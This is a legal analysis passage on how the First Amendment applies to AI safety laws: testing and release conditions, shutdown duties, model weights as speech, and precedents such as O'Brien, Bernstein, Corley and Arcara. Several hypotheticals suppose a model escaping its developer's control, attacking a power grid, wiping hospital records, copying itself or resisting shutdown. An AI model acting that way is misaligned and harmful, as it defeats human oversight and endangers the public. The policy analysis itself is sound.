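Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting for three justices, thought that *O'Brien* had no bearing on the case. The Court had used it for laws on conduct that occasionally apply to an expressive act, such as laws about altering draft cards, sleeping in parks, re-entering military bases and public nudity. She suggested that a law about sexually explicit websites did not belong on that list. She also called the majority's reasoning circular because it defined an adult's right to view the material as a right to view it after an age check, and then found that the age check did not directly burden that right. A writer on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) wanted even more lenient review of the Texas law but agreed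 with Kagan that *O'Brien* was "a very bad fit."

Kagan's list helps classify AI duties. A law that requires tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation resembles the first four items on her list, because it applies regardless of what the model outputs. A law that forbids the release of models that explain how to grow a dangerous virus looks more like the fifth.

### Worked example: testing for help with biological weapons

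Suppose a state requires developers to test every frontier model before release to see whether it substantially helps people make biological weapons. Developers must keep records of the tests for five years. For now, assume the law imposes no consequences if the tests show that a model does help.

Testing may involve no expression for the law to burden. The developer's staff question a model inside the company, and nobody outside sees the answers or would take the testing for a message. If a court agreed, it would apply only rational-basis review. The record-keeping requires people to write things down, but a private log is a much smaller imposition than a published statement. A cautious judge might still follow *TikTok*, assume that the First Amendment applies, and apply *O'Brien*'s four conditions.

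**Constitutional power.** States have general authority to protect health and safety, so they can easily meet this condition. Congress would rely on its power over interstate commerce. A company might argue that federal law overrides a state's rule or that the rule interferes with interstate trade, but those are not free speech objections.

**The law must further an important interest.** Preventing an epidemic is obviously important, but testing alone may not prevent one, since a developer could discover that its model is dangerous and release it anyway. The state would answer that developers usually fix problems they know about, and that it could later use the records to identify those who had ignored a warning. Under *Albertini*, the state would only have to show that it would prevent weapons less effectively without the tests. It would still need evidence that models can help people make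 such weapons and that the tests detect this ability.

**An interest unrelated to suppressing expression.** The testing duty should pass, because the state does not penalize any answer.

**No more burden than necessary.** The developer must spend money and perhaps some weeks on the required tests, but they only delay the speech that reaches the public. A court would have little reason to object unless the tests were so expensive that developers gave up on releasing models.

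Now add a release condition. The developer may not release the model until it stops giving substantial help with biological weapons.

The first condition does not change, but the second becomes easier for the state to meet, because a rule that keeps dangerous models off the market does more to prevent weapons than a file of test results does.

The third requirement becomes much harder to meet. The state will say that it cares about epidemics and does not object to any idea. The developer will reply that the model's answers do harm only if somebody reads, understands and follows them, whereas O'Brien's burned card was useless to the draft board whether or not anyone watched it burn. On this view, the state is worried about communicative impact, as California was in *Stromberg*. The developer can add that it could avoid the law by changing what the model says.

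The state's reply depends partly on how the model would help someone cause harm. Some models can design a protein or operate laboratory software without explaining anything, and the harm from such work does not depend on anyone reading the output. A release condition that covered only those abilities would have a good claim to review under the *O'Brien* test. The claim would be weaker if the condition also covered written advice, as most realistic safety tests do. The Court's cases on harmful messages (*Renton* and *Boos*) and on dangerous information (*Holder*) bear directly on this dispute.

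If the state loses on the third condition, it faces strict scrutiny. The majority in *Paxton* could name only one free speech case, *Holder*, in which the Court had held that strict scrutiny applied and that the law passed it.

The fourth condition also becomes harder to meet, though the state could still meet it. The public would lose all of the model's output on subjects like tax law and poetry because of its potential output on viruses. A developer that runs the model on its own computers could screen out dangerous requests or limit some features to vetted scientists, so a rule that ignored such safeguards might burden substantially more speech than necessary. The state could avoid this problem by allowing release with adequate safeguards. The state has a stronger argument for restricting open-weight models, because users can strip out the safeguards, but the burden is also heavier because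 the state would be forbidding publication of the weights altogether.

### Shutdown, protocol and care duties

A shutdown duty passes the same test more easily. A developer that builds a reliable way to stop its own copies of a model is not expressing anything, and its customers can keep using the model as before. The state's interest is in regaining control of a system that is, for example, attacking a power grid, and the attack does damage whether or not anyone reads the model's output.

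But if the state ordered a developer to use the switch to shut down a popular chatbot, millions of people would lose a source of information, and after *TikTok* a court would probably at least assume that the First Amendment applied. The order should still pass the third condition if the model had escaped its developer's control, but probably not if officials gave the order because of what the model had been telling people.

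The four conditions are harder to apply to protocol and care duties in the abstract, because the effect of these duties depends on what the developer does. A protocol that requires guards at the data center raises no speech issue. Enforcing a protocol that commits the developer to withhold any model that fails a bioweapons test raises the same problem as a release condition, although the state could point out that the developer chose the commitment. Either precaution might satisfy a care duty, so a developer would find it easier to challenge a court's specific finding of carelessness than the duty itself.

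### The 2024 defense of SB 1047

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein wrote their Lawfare article shortly after the California senate passed SB 1047. They disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed that the First Amendment objection to it was weak. Under the version they discussed, a developer could either certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility of extremely hazardous capabilities or take precautions to stop people from using them. The legislature later replaced this scheme with the duty of reasonable care.

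Because they regard models as tools for expression, they think a court should apply intermediate scrutiny at most, and they apply *O'Brien*. The Supreme Court has accepted interests as modest as preventing petty crime and preserving access to broadcast television, so preventing mass casualties must qualify. The bill targeted hazardous capabilities and did not have to be the mildest possible measure. On the third condition, they argue that the bill restricted weights because of what the weights do, not because of anything the weights express.

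That last point is convincing for a model that acts by itself, but less so for one that explains things to people. In case a court disagrees with them about expression, the authors also note that the Supreme Court allows restrictions on some very dangerous speech, including speech integral to crime and speech that materially assists foreign terrorists. But a state that has to rely on that argument is already defending a restriction on speech and has lost much of the benefit of *O'Brien*.

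They also describe two versions of the law that they think would fail because neither would be well matched to the goal of safety. In one, California rejects every developer's safety certification without reading it. In the other, it deliberately sets standards so high that nobody can meet them. But they do not think a rule becomes unconstitutional merely because it keeps a model off the market until safety research catches up. They compare such a rule to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought.

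The comparison works well for the fourth condition, since both restrictions are meant to end when the danger does. It works less well for the third, because a burning effigy can start a forest fire even if nobody knows whom it represents, while a recipe is dangerous only to the extent that someone can follow it. Protesters can also express their message with a painted sign until rain ends the fire danger. A developer can likewise publish its opinions in other ways, but the people who wanted the model's answers may have no substitute.

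### Two replies

One reply is that governments can too easily claim an important interest. In *O'Brien*, the Court accepted a list of administrative uses for a draft card. If that was enough, a legislature could justify almost any restriction on AI by citing a possible catastrophe, and *TikTok* suggests that it would not have to wait for one to happen. The majority in *Paxton* answered that intermediate scrutiny is "deferential but not toothless." Texas had conceded, for example, that it could not make adults prove their age with an affidavit from a biological parent. Such review catches absurd rules and obvious pretexts, but it is less useful when a legislature sincerely overestimates a danger, unless judges insist on evidence about what models can do.

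The other reply is that a standard no model can meet is a ban, whatever the legislature calls it. The 2024 Lawfare article acknowledged that there was no reliable way to stop users from getting around a model's safeguards, and that a state might unintentionally prohibit all models if it failed every one that an expert could trick even once. Developers could cite *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), which concerned a federal law against showing indecent material to minors online. Websites could defend themselves by checking ages, but in many cases the technology to do so did not exist. In *Paxton*, the majority called that defense "illusory" and described the federal law as a ban on speech between adults.

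*Reno* does not settle the matter, because Congress had openly targeted speech for its content, while a release condition may not do so. But even under *O'Brien*, a standard that is impossible to meet should count against the state. Justice Harlan joined the majority in 1968 on the understanding that the test left room for challenges to a neutral rule that entirely keeps a speaker from reaching a significant audience. Such a challenge would not have helped O'Brien, who had many other ways to oppose the draft.

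Barthold also cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to argue that liability can limit what readers have access to. A Los Angeles ordinance held booksellers responsible for obscene books whether or not they knew what was in them. The Supreme Court struck it down because booksellers would protect themselves by stocking only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. A developer required to guarantee that its model would never help with a weapon might similarly make it refuse ordinary questions about biology.

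Both replies are stronger against a rule that demands perfection than against SB 1047 as the legislature passed it. The final bill prohibited release only if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable, so a developer whose safeguards occasionally failed could still have argued that the remaining risk was reasonable.

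## Encryption, DVD and gun-file cases: restricting the release of model weights

A release condition bars a developer from publishing a model's weights until the model passes. A shutdown duty could also prevent publication, even without mentioning it. If a law required a developer to be able to stop every copy of its model, a developer that had published the weights could not comply, because it cannot control copies on other people's computers. SB 1047 avoided this result by limiting a "full shutdown" to copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer." Other parts of the bill still discouraged open releases. The 2024 Lawfare article accepted that the draft it discussed would prevent some of them, because a developer probably could not maintain the required precautions after publishing the weights.

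These limits raise a First Amendment problem only if publishing weights is speech or if they burden someone else's speech. The closest precedents concern other files that do something when a computer runs them: encryption programs, a trading program, a program that unlocks DVDs, and designs for plastic guns.

### Encryption: Karn, Bernstein and Junger

In the 1990s the federal government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it. In 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether this rule covered *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code (the form of a program that people write and read) of several encryption programs. The department replied that it had no jurisdiction over the book. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a "defense article," on the same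 list as tanks and radar systems.

Karn sued. The government argued that it controlled the diskette because a computer could use it to encrypt messages with little extra work, not because people might learn from reading it. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government, holding that the regulation was content-neutral and met the *O'Brien* test. An appeals court sent the case back the next year because the export rules had changed, so the ruling carries little weight as precedent. The facts are still useful because the book and the diskette held the same text, and the government did not restrict the book, which was the version people would read.

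Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley who wanted to share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, had more success. The State Department refused to let him release either the source code or his paper about it, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024). In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, the government transferred control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which issued its own rules, and the judge struck those down too.

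In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit affirmed the district court by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to state hypotheses precisely and let colleagues check their work, much as economists use graphs. She expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs, because the record did not show anyone using it for expression. The dissenting judge considered encryption source code a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

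The victory lost its legal force in September 1999, when a majority of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case and their order in *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never took place because the dispute became moot. Lawyers still cite the opinion for the slogan "code is speech," but it binds no court, and it covered only source code as cryptographers use it.

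The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Another professor, Peter Junger, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work, and he challenged the same export rules. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, just as musicians use scores that most people cannot read. It did not require evidence that anyone had used Junger's code this way. The court considered the code's ability to run a computer only when choosing the level of review, which was intermediate scrutiny. It then sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

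### Programs that act: Vartuli and Corley

In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The seller had encouraged customers to follow the program's signals automatically. The federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission said that the seller had to register as a trading adviser. The court applied no heightened scrutiny and found that the First Amendment did not bar this use of the registration rule, because the program was meant to cause trades "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient." It distinguished software distributed to convey information or opinions.

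The next year the court decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted source and object code for a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. Film studios sued him under a federal law against distributing tools that defeat copy protection. The court asked who was receiving the communication. A programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech. A programmer's communication with an ordinary user through a program may be protected, depending on what it conveys. Source or object code that one programmer shares with another is speech because a skilled reader can understand it.

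The court still ruled against Corley. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law because it restricted the program for its ability to unlock DVDs, regardless of what the code might teach a programmer. The court found it irrelevant that someone had to click a mouse to start the program.

A state could therefore lose the argument over whether weights are speech and still win under *Corley*. Its best case would be a model that can break into a computer network by itself, since that harm, like the unlocking of a DVD, does not depend on anyone understanding a message. *Corley* is less helpful against a model that explains how to grow a virus, because a person still has to read the explanation and decide to act on it, whereas the customers in *Vartuli* were supposed to act without making that decision.

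### Gun files: Defense Distributed

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on 3D printers, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. After the State Department invoked its export rules in 2013, the company took its files down and sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to block the rules while the case continued. The majority relied on the government's interest in national security and did not decide the First Amendment question. One judge dissented, citing *Corley*. The government later settled, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts.

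In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing the files for the state's residents. That November, the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey who lacks a gun manufacturer's license digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. The parties spent years disputing whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit chose Texas in 2022, but a New Jersey court already had the case and refused to return it.

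On February 12, 2026, three judges unanimously ruled against the company in the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that code can be speech, but that courts cannot assume it is, because code is also functional. A person who claims protection must show that the particular use of code burdened by the law communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent." To decide whether it covers a given file, a court should consider:

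1. the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
2. how people use the code in context;
3. who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
4. whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
5. what it communicates, if anything.

The Third Circuit rejected the comparison with musical scores because a score has no purely functional use. It preferred a comparison with aeronautical charts, which convey information but which pilots rely on as tools. Another court had likened such charts to a compass and contrasted them with a book about mushrooms. Krause also borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr: robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach bank robbery, but that does not make the robbery speech.

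The court dismissed the case because the company had listed file formats without explaining what the files contained, how people used them or which ones the New Jersey law covered. Some files might have described the history of the Liberator, which the law did not forbid. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add details. The Third Circuit therefore never decided that gun files are functional or chose a level of review.

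Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to adopt the *Junger* approach, under which code that communicates is speech and its function matters only when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. The company complains that the new test forces people to provide expert-level technical detail before they can gather evidence. It also reports that a federal trial court in Florida adopted the five factors within two weeks and denied another plaintiff temporary relief for lack of facts.

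New Jersey initially chose not to respond to the petition in *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), but the U.S. Supreme Court asked for a response and the state filed one on November 25, according to the Court's docket. As of December 2, the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case. Even if it does, it could decide only the petition's first question, the dispute over Texas and New Jersey.

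### Are weights speech?

A victory for Defense Distributed would not necessarily settle the question for model weights, because *Junger* protects source code. Developers write the source code that trains and runs their models, but they do not write the weights themselves.

Rozenshtein illustrates the difference with a toy model. Anyone who knows basic Python can quickly follow the code that creates the model, but even an expert cannot understand the list of numbers that makes up its weights, and a real model has billions of weights. He places weights with object code, on the functional side of the line, because people use them mainly to make a computer do something. He considers the objection that weights resemble scientific data, such as the raw output of a seismograph, which is just as dull to read and may still deserve protection. He replies that people rarely use weights to describe the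 world.

He concedes that a government could not ban the sale of a video game just because its object code is unreadable, since players have a right to the game itself, and that people may have a similar right to use AI models. But he points out that most users reach models over the internet and never need the weights. He also concedes that someone might publish weights to protest AI regulation. In that case, he would apply the *O'Brien* test and expect the government to win.

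Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also separate weights from the algorithms behind them, and think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms but not the weights. Under their approach, a state could bar a developer from releasing a dangerous model while letting it publish a paper on how the model works. The State Department made a similar distinction in *Karn*, allowing export of the book but not the diskette.

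Civil-liberties groups and many researchers disagree. In 2024 a federal agency asked for comments on open-weight models while the press was reporting that the government might control their export. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a response that prominent academics in computer science and law also signed. It warned that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment and "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue." The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

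The scientific argument is strongest for people who study models. A researcher who can only send questions to a company's servers cannot trace how the model reaches an answer, change part of it or be sure that the company will not replace it halfway through an experiment. Rozenshtein's point about online access therefore applies better to ordinary users than to this researcher. Barthold argues, though about a model's answers rather than its weights, that a state cannot evade people's right to receive information by blocking the channel that carries it. Publishing weights is one such channel, and for some users the only one that does not depend on a company's permission.

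Some supporters of this position want a better theory than the encryption cases provide. Dean Ball, a commentator quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks defenders of frontier AI as expression must move beyond "code is speech" and find cases whose facts show that creating, distributing and using a model is expressive. The Third Circuit's test makes such facts even more important.

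That test could give different answers for two releases of the same kind of file. Suppose a university laboratory publishes weights with a paper so that other scientists can check its results. The intended recipients are people, the purpose is partly to support a scientific claim, and other laboratories can testify that they used the weights this way. This is close to Bernstein's situation. A company that posts weights so that customers can build them into products has a weaker claim, because the recipients mostly load the file into a machine and never look inside. The company would need to rely on the model's output to users, or on its own design choices, which Barthold thinks *Moody* protects as editorial decisions.

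Scientists and the company's customers can use the same download, so a law that stops customers from obtaining the weights may also stop scientists, unless it allows a developer to share them privately with qualified researchers. A court applying intermediate scrutiny would have less reason to object to a law with that exception. The exception would not satisfy someone who thinks the government should have no say in who counts as a qualified researcher.

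### Would better interpretability change the answer?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. The 2024 Lawfare article cited the difficulty of this research as evidence that weights are not expression, since leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin to understand a medium-sized model. That evidence could become outdated. In 2024, for example, Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity inside a Claude model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

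This weakens the claim that nobody can learn anything from the inside of a model, but Rozenshtein's argument does not require that claim. He accepts that experts can study weights by running the model or using sophisticated analysis. The Anthropic researchers ran the model and used other software to interpret its activity, rather than reading the weights as a programmer reads source code.

Better interpretability tools help with the audience-understanding part of the *Spence* test, but they do little to show that the developer intended to say anything through billions of automatically adjusted numbers. Kerr's objection to *Junger* applies here too. He observed that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, yet selling padlocks is not speech merely because buyers can take them apart and learn from them.

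But interpretability could make a difference in particular cases. Suppose a researcher believes she has found where a model stores a certain fact. She changes a few weights by hand so that the model gives a different answer, then publishes the altered file so colleagues can test her theory. She chose those numbers herself to demonstrate an idea, and her audience knows what to look for. A court could reasonably treat her file like Bernstein's source code while denying the same treatment to the original weights.

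The same research could affect how strictly a court reviews a release condition. If developers learn to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that users cannot restore it, a state will find it harder to justify a ban on publishing the whole model, because it could require the removal instead. The developer might then object that the state was dictating the model's content, but fewer people would lose access to the model's other capabilities.

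### Is a release condition like an export license?

Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get the government's permission before publishing his code. The Ninth Circuit faulted the rule because it burdened scientific expression by requiring a license before publication, gave officials "boundless discretion," and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. Officials could refuse a license on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, and an applicant could not challenge a final refusal in court. Under such a system, an official can silence someone by delaying a decision, and it is hard to tell whether the real objection was to the message.

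These faults matter only if the license has a close enough connection to expression, so the Ninth Circuit first had to decide whether source code was expressive. If weights are not speech, and a court finds no serious burden on anyone else's speech, then requiring a permit to release them is not a prior restraint, just as requiring a permit to sell a drug is not.

If a court does treat weights as speech, a release condition like SB 1047's would still differ from the export rules because the developer would not have to apply for permission. The threat of a large fine might discourage publication, but courts generally distinguish punishing speech afterward from requiring permission first. If the attorney general sought an injunction, a judge would hear both sides, which the licensing officials in Bernstein did not have to do. An order against publication would still be a prior restraint, though,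 and the state would need a very strong justification. Lawsuits asking courts to halt model development raise a related problem.

A system in which an agency must approve every release would look much more like the export rules. Mark and Scher call such a system, modeled on the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, an administrative prior restraint. They think courts would probably allow it even if the First Amendment protects models, because the approval process gives developers procedural protection. They are more pessimistic about classifying AI research as secret. They regard that as a classic prior restraint, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

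Their optimism about release approvals depends on a legislature getting the details right. If an official could reject a model whenever its risk seemed "unreasonable," with no deadline and no appeal, the system would repeat the faults of the licensing scheme in *Bernstein*. A published standard would limit the official's discretion but would be hard to write for a technology that changes every few months. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would make the government prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a release, comes closer to those requirements than agency approval does.

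### A shutdown duty that reaches every copy

A legislature could also restrict open weights by dropping the words "controlled by a developer" from SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown. Every developer would then have to be able to stop every copy of its model. Adding an off switch to published weights would not satisfy this duty, because users can run the weights with their own software and leave the switch out. In practice, the developer would have to keep the weights private.

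The state could in some respects defend this rule more easily than a release condition. The rule would apply to every frontier model, whatever its output, and would aim to preserve the ability to stop a dangerous model. That purpose seems unrelated to any message, as the *O'Brien* test requires. The rule would also require no license, and no official would choose which models to approve.

The rule would forbid publication even of models that had passed every safety test. A developer blocked by a release condition can fix its model and try again, but no change to the model would make an open release lawful under this duty. If publishing weights is speech, or if users have a right to obtain them, a court could find that the state had burdened far more expression than necessary. The state would have a better case if it applied the wider duty only to models found in testing to be able to copy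 themselves, attack other computers or resist attempts to stop them.

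## Arcara v. Cloud Books: general laws that draw no First Amendment review

Governments usually pass the *O'Brien* test, but it still requires them to justify the burden on speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore without applying any First Amendment test, because the reason for closing it had nothing to do with books. If a duty on AI developers falls under the same rule, a court would apply only rational-basis review, and the state would not need evidence that the disaster it fears is likely.

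### The bookstore in Kenmore

In the fall of 1982, a sheriff's deputy went undercover at the Village Books and News Store, an adult bookstore in Kenmore, New York. He reported that customers performed sex acts within sight of the proprietor, that men offered him sex for money at least four times, and that the management knew about this activity. The district attorney, Richard Arcara, sued under a public health law that closes a building for a year if people use it for prostitution or "lewdness." The case did not depend on whether any of the books were obscene.

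New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, applied *O'Brien* and ruled for the bookstore. It thought the state met the first three conditions but failed the fourth, because a judge could order the illegal acts to stop without interrupting the sale of books.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that *O'Brien* "has no relevance" to a law that penalizes nonexpressive activity. David O'Brien had at least claimed to be sending a message by burning his draft card, whereas the sexual activity in the store expressed nothing that the First Amendment protects. Closing the store would make it harder to sell books, but Burger noted that nearly every legal penalty has some effect on speech. For example, someone who pays damages has less money for political advertisements, and a thief in prison cannot speak in public places.

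The bookseller also called the closure a prior restraint. Burger disagreed, because the owner could sell the same books at another address and because no official had decided in advance that any particular book was forbidden.

The majority left two exceptions. First Amendment review still applies if conduct with a significant expressive element "drew the legal remedy in the first place," as in *O'Brien*, or if a law about nonexpressive activity inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, as the tax on newsprint and ink did in *Minneapolis Star*.

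A generally worded law can still draw First Amendment review. The dissent cited *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), in which the Court overturned a conviction under an ordinary trespass law. Burger replied that the defendant had trespassed to hand out religious literature, so her offense was closely connected to her speech.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined the majority and agreed that arresting a newscaster for a traffic violation should not require First Amendment analysis. But she warned that the First Amendment would clearly apply if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a bookstore because it sold indecent books. An attorney general who sued an AI company for negligence because its chatbot had insulted the governor would face the same objection, though the company would need evidence of that motive.

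Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought courts should consider a law's effect on speech as well as its target. The state could have arrested the customers, but it sought to close the store for a year. He feared that officials could now suppress books they disliked by finding some unrelated offense on the premises. He doubted that booksellers could prove the officials' hidden motive quickly enough to protect themselves.

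In *TikTok*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated *Arcara*'s two exceptions and suggested that the number of causal steps between a rule and its effect on speech might matter. A duty to secure a data center is many steps away from what a chatbot tells a user, while a duty to make the chatbot refuse certain questions is one step away.

### What the remand means for New York

The Supreme Court sent the case back to New York, where the bookstore won. In *People ex rel. Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), the New York Court of Appeals unanimously held that the state constitution gave the store more protection than the First Amendment did. Chief Judge Sol Wachtler wrote that the test "is not who is aimed at but who is hit." The state had to prove that closing the store was no broader than necessary, but the prosecutor had not arrested any customers or asked for an order against their conduct. If those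 measures had failed, the state could have closed the store.

A developer challenging a New York law could therefore lose under the First Amendment and still win under the state constitution. It would probably have to sue in state court, because federal courts generally cannot order state officials to obey state law. It would also have to persuade the judges that offering an AI model is protected like selling books. Nobody in *Arcara* disputed that selling books is protected.

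The state test is stricter than *O'Brien* as federal courts now apply it, because New York would have to show that milder measures would fail before it could shut down a chatbot that millions of people use.

The RAISE Act is not very vulnerable to this argument, because a fine for failing to write or follow a safety plan does not take a model away from its users. The New York Court of Appeals accepted that some effects on speech are too slight to matter, and cited O'Connor's example of a traffic arrest. A developer that could not operate in the state because it had not filed a disclosure statement could then operate by filing one. The deployment ban in the 2025 version of the act would have been more vulnerable. If New York restored the ban, it would probably have to show why safeguards or limits on particular features would not be enough.

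### Cohen v. Cowles Media: a general law enforced against the press

The harm in *Arcara* was unrelated to what the store sold. The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.* (1991), where a newspaper broke a general law by publishing something true.

During Minnesota's 1982 election for governor, Dan Cohen, who worked with the Republican campaign, gave two newspapers court records about the other party's candidate for lieutenant governor. The records showed that she had once been convicted of stealing $6 worth of sewing materials. Reporters promised to keep Cohen's name secret, but their editors printed it, and his employer fired him the same day. A jury awarded him $200,000 for his losses. The state supreme court threw out the award. It held that the First Amendment barred enforcing the promise under promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets courts enforce some promises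 even without a contract.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four and sent the case back. Justice Byron White reasoned that the doctrine applies to everyone in Minnesota and does not single out the press. Newspapers must also obey copyright, labor and antitrust laws, and a reporter may not break into an office to get a story. He distinguished cases in which "the State itself defined the content of publications that would trigger liability," because the newspapers in Cohen's case had decided for themselves what to promise.

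This reasoning could help a state enforce a protocol duty. If a developer promises in its safety framework to withhold a model that fails a bioweapons test, the state can argue that it is only enforcing the developer's own promise. The comparison is imperfect because the newspapers could have refused to promise anything, while California requires large developers to have a framework. Still, a developer that voluntarily made an unusually strict promise would have a weaker objection than one that wrote down what an official demanded.

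The dissenters thought the majority relied too much on the law's generality. Blackmun cited *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), where the Court had protected a magazine's parody from a general law against deliberately causing emotional distress. Justice David Souter wanted to weigh Cohen's interest against the public's interest in knowing who had leaked the records. The majority distinguished *Hustler* partly because Cohen was suing over a lost job and not over his feelings or reputation. *Cohen* therefore does not allow a state to punish any speech it likes through a general law.

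### Ordinary negligence and a duty written for AI

Suppose a company tests an AI model on a poorly secured network, and the model gets out and wipes a hospital's records. To win an ordinary negligence case, the hospital would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused the loss. A construction firm that carelessly cut the hospital's power cable would face the same kind of claim. Negligence law would apply to the AI company even if it didn't make chatbots, just as New York's nuisance law would have applied to the Kenmore store even if it hadn't sold books.

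Suppose a state passes a statute requiring only frontier AI developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. The developer might have to take the same precautions, but it would have two new arguments.

First, it could invoke *Arcara*'s exception for laws that single out people engaged in expression. xAI made a similar argument in April 2026 against a Colorado law requiring developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports that xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data. According to HR Dive, the court suspended enforcement at both sides' request while Colorado worked on new rules or a replacement law, so the order did not resolve the First Amendment question.

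A law that applies to only one industry, such as a safety rule for nuclear plants, does not restrict expression for that reason alone. A law that identifies models by the computation used to train them could cover a system that designs proteins as well as one that writes essays. The state would argue that it regulates developers because their products are dangerous. *Minneapolis Star* and later press tax cases largely determine whether that argument is enough when a law falls on only a few companies.

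The developer can also argue that the statute defines the harm partly by what a model says. Ordinary negligence law does not list things that a product may not tell people, but SB 1047 covered cyberattacks for which a model had given "precise instructions." That provision would have had the state itself define some of the content that triggered liability, which is the situation White distinguished in *Cohen*. A legislature could reduce the problem by limiting the duty to attacks that a model carries out itself, but the duty would then leave out much of the danger from weapons advice.

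Courts have already considered similar duties for social media companies. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against platform features that could cause users to commit suicide, buy drugs, develop eating disorders or become addicted to social media. He concluded that the provisions "clearly impose content-based restrictions on speech" (quoted in MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*). Developers are likely to cite the ruling, although it is not a close precedent for a duty to stop AI agents from damaging power grids, because it was preliminary and several of the listed harms depend heavily on what users see. In a challenge to a South Carolina law, NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, makes a similar argument against a duty of "reasonable care" for websites.

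### When the harmful act is an output

Even ordinary negligence law can raise a First Amendment problem, because a language model acts by producing output. If a user follows a model's instructions for making a nerve agent, the developer can argue that it is being penalized for expression.

Some supporters of AI safety laws accept part of this argument. Salib writes that such laws will have to limit what AI systems are allowed to "say," although he denies that AI outputs are protected speech. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks the outputs probably are protected, subject to existing exceptions such as defamation.

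Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate a poisonous species that it described as safe, and needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable for negligence or for selling a defective product. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) argues that courts should treat most information from chatbots the same way. Tone, who works for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, worries that developers would otherwise make their models avoid whole subjects.

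The comparison gives the developer limited support. The Ninth Circuit decided, partly on free speech grounds, that tort law imposed no duty on the publisher. If a legislature created a duty by statute, a court would have to decide whether the Constitution allowed it. Tone also describes cases that publishers lost at an early stage, including one over a detailed manual for hired killers.

Plaintiffs cannot avoid the First Amendment issue just by challenging a product's design. A family sued Netflix over a daughter's suicide after the release of a series about a teenager who kills herself. They blamed the company's recommendation algorithm, but the court said there would be no claim without the content. A judge could reason similarly if a plaintiff's only complaint about an AI model is that it should have been trained not to answer a question.

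Blackmun noted an odd result of this distinction in his *Arcara* dissent. The Kenmore store would apparently have received more constitutional protection if its books had encouraged the customers' behavior than if they had no effect on it. By the same reasoning, a developer would have a better defense if its model had explained how to attack a computer network than if the model had attacked the network itself. Blackmun called the result paradoxical, but it follows from the majority's rule, because a state that objects to what books encourage is objecting to the books and has to justify that objection.

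### An agent that damages a computer system

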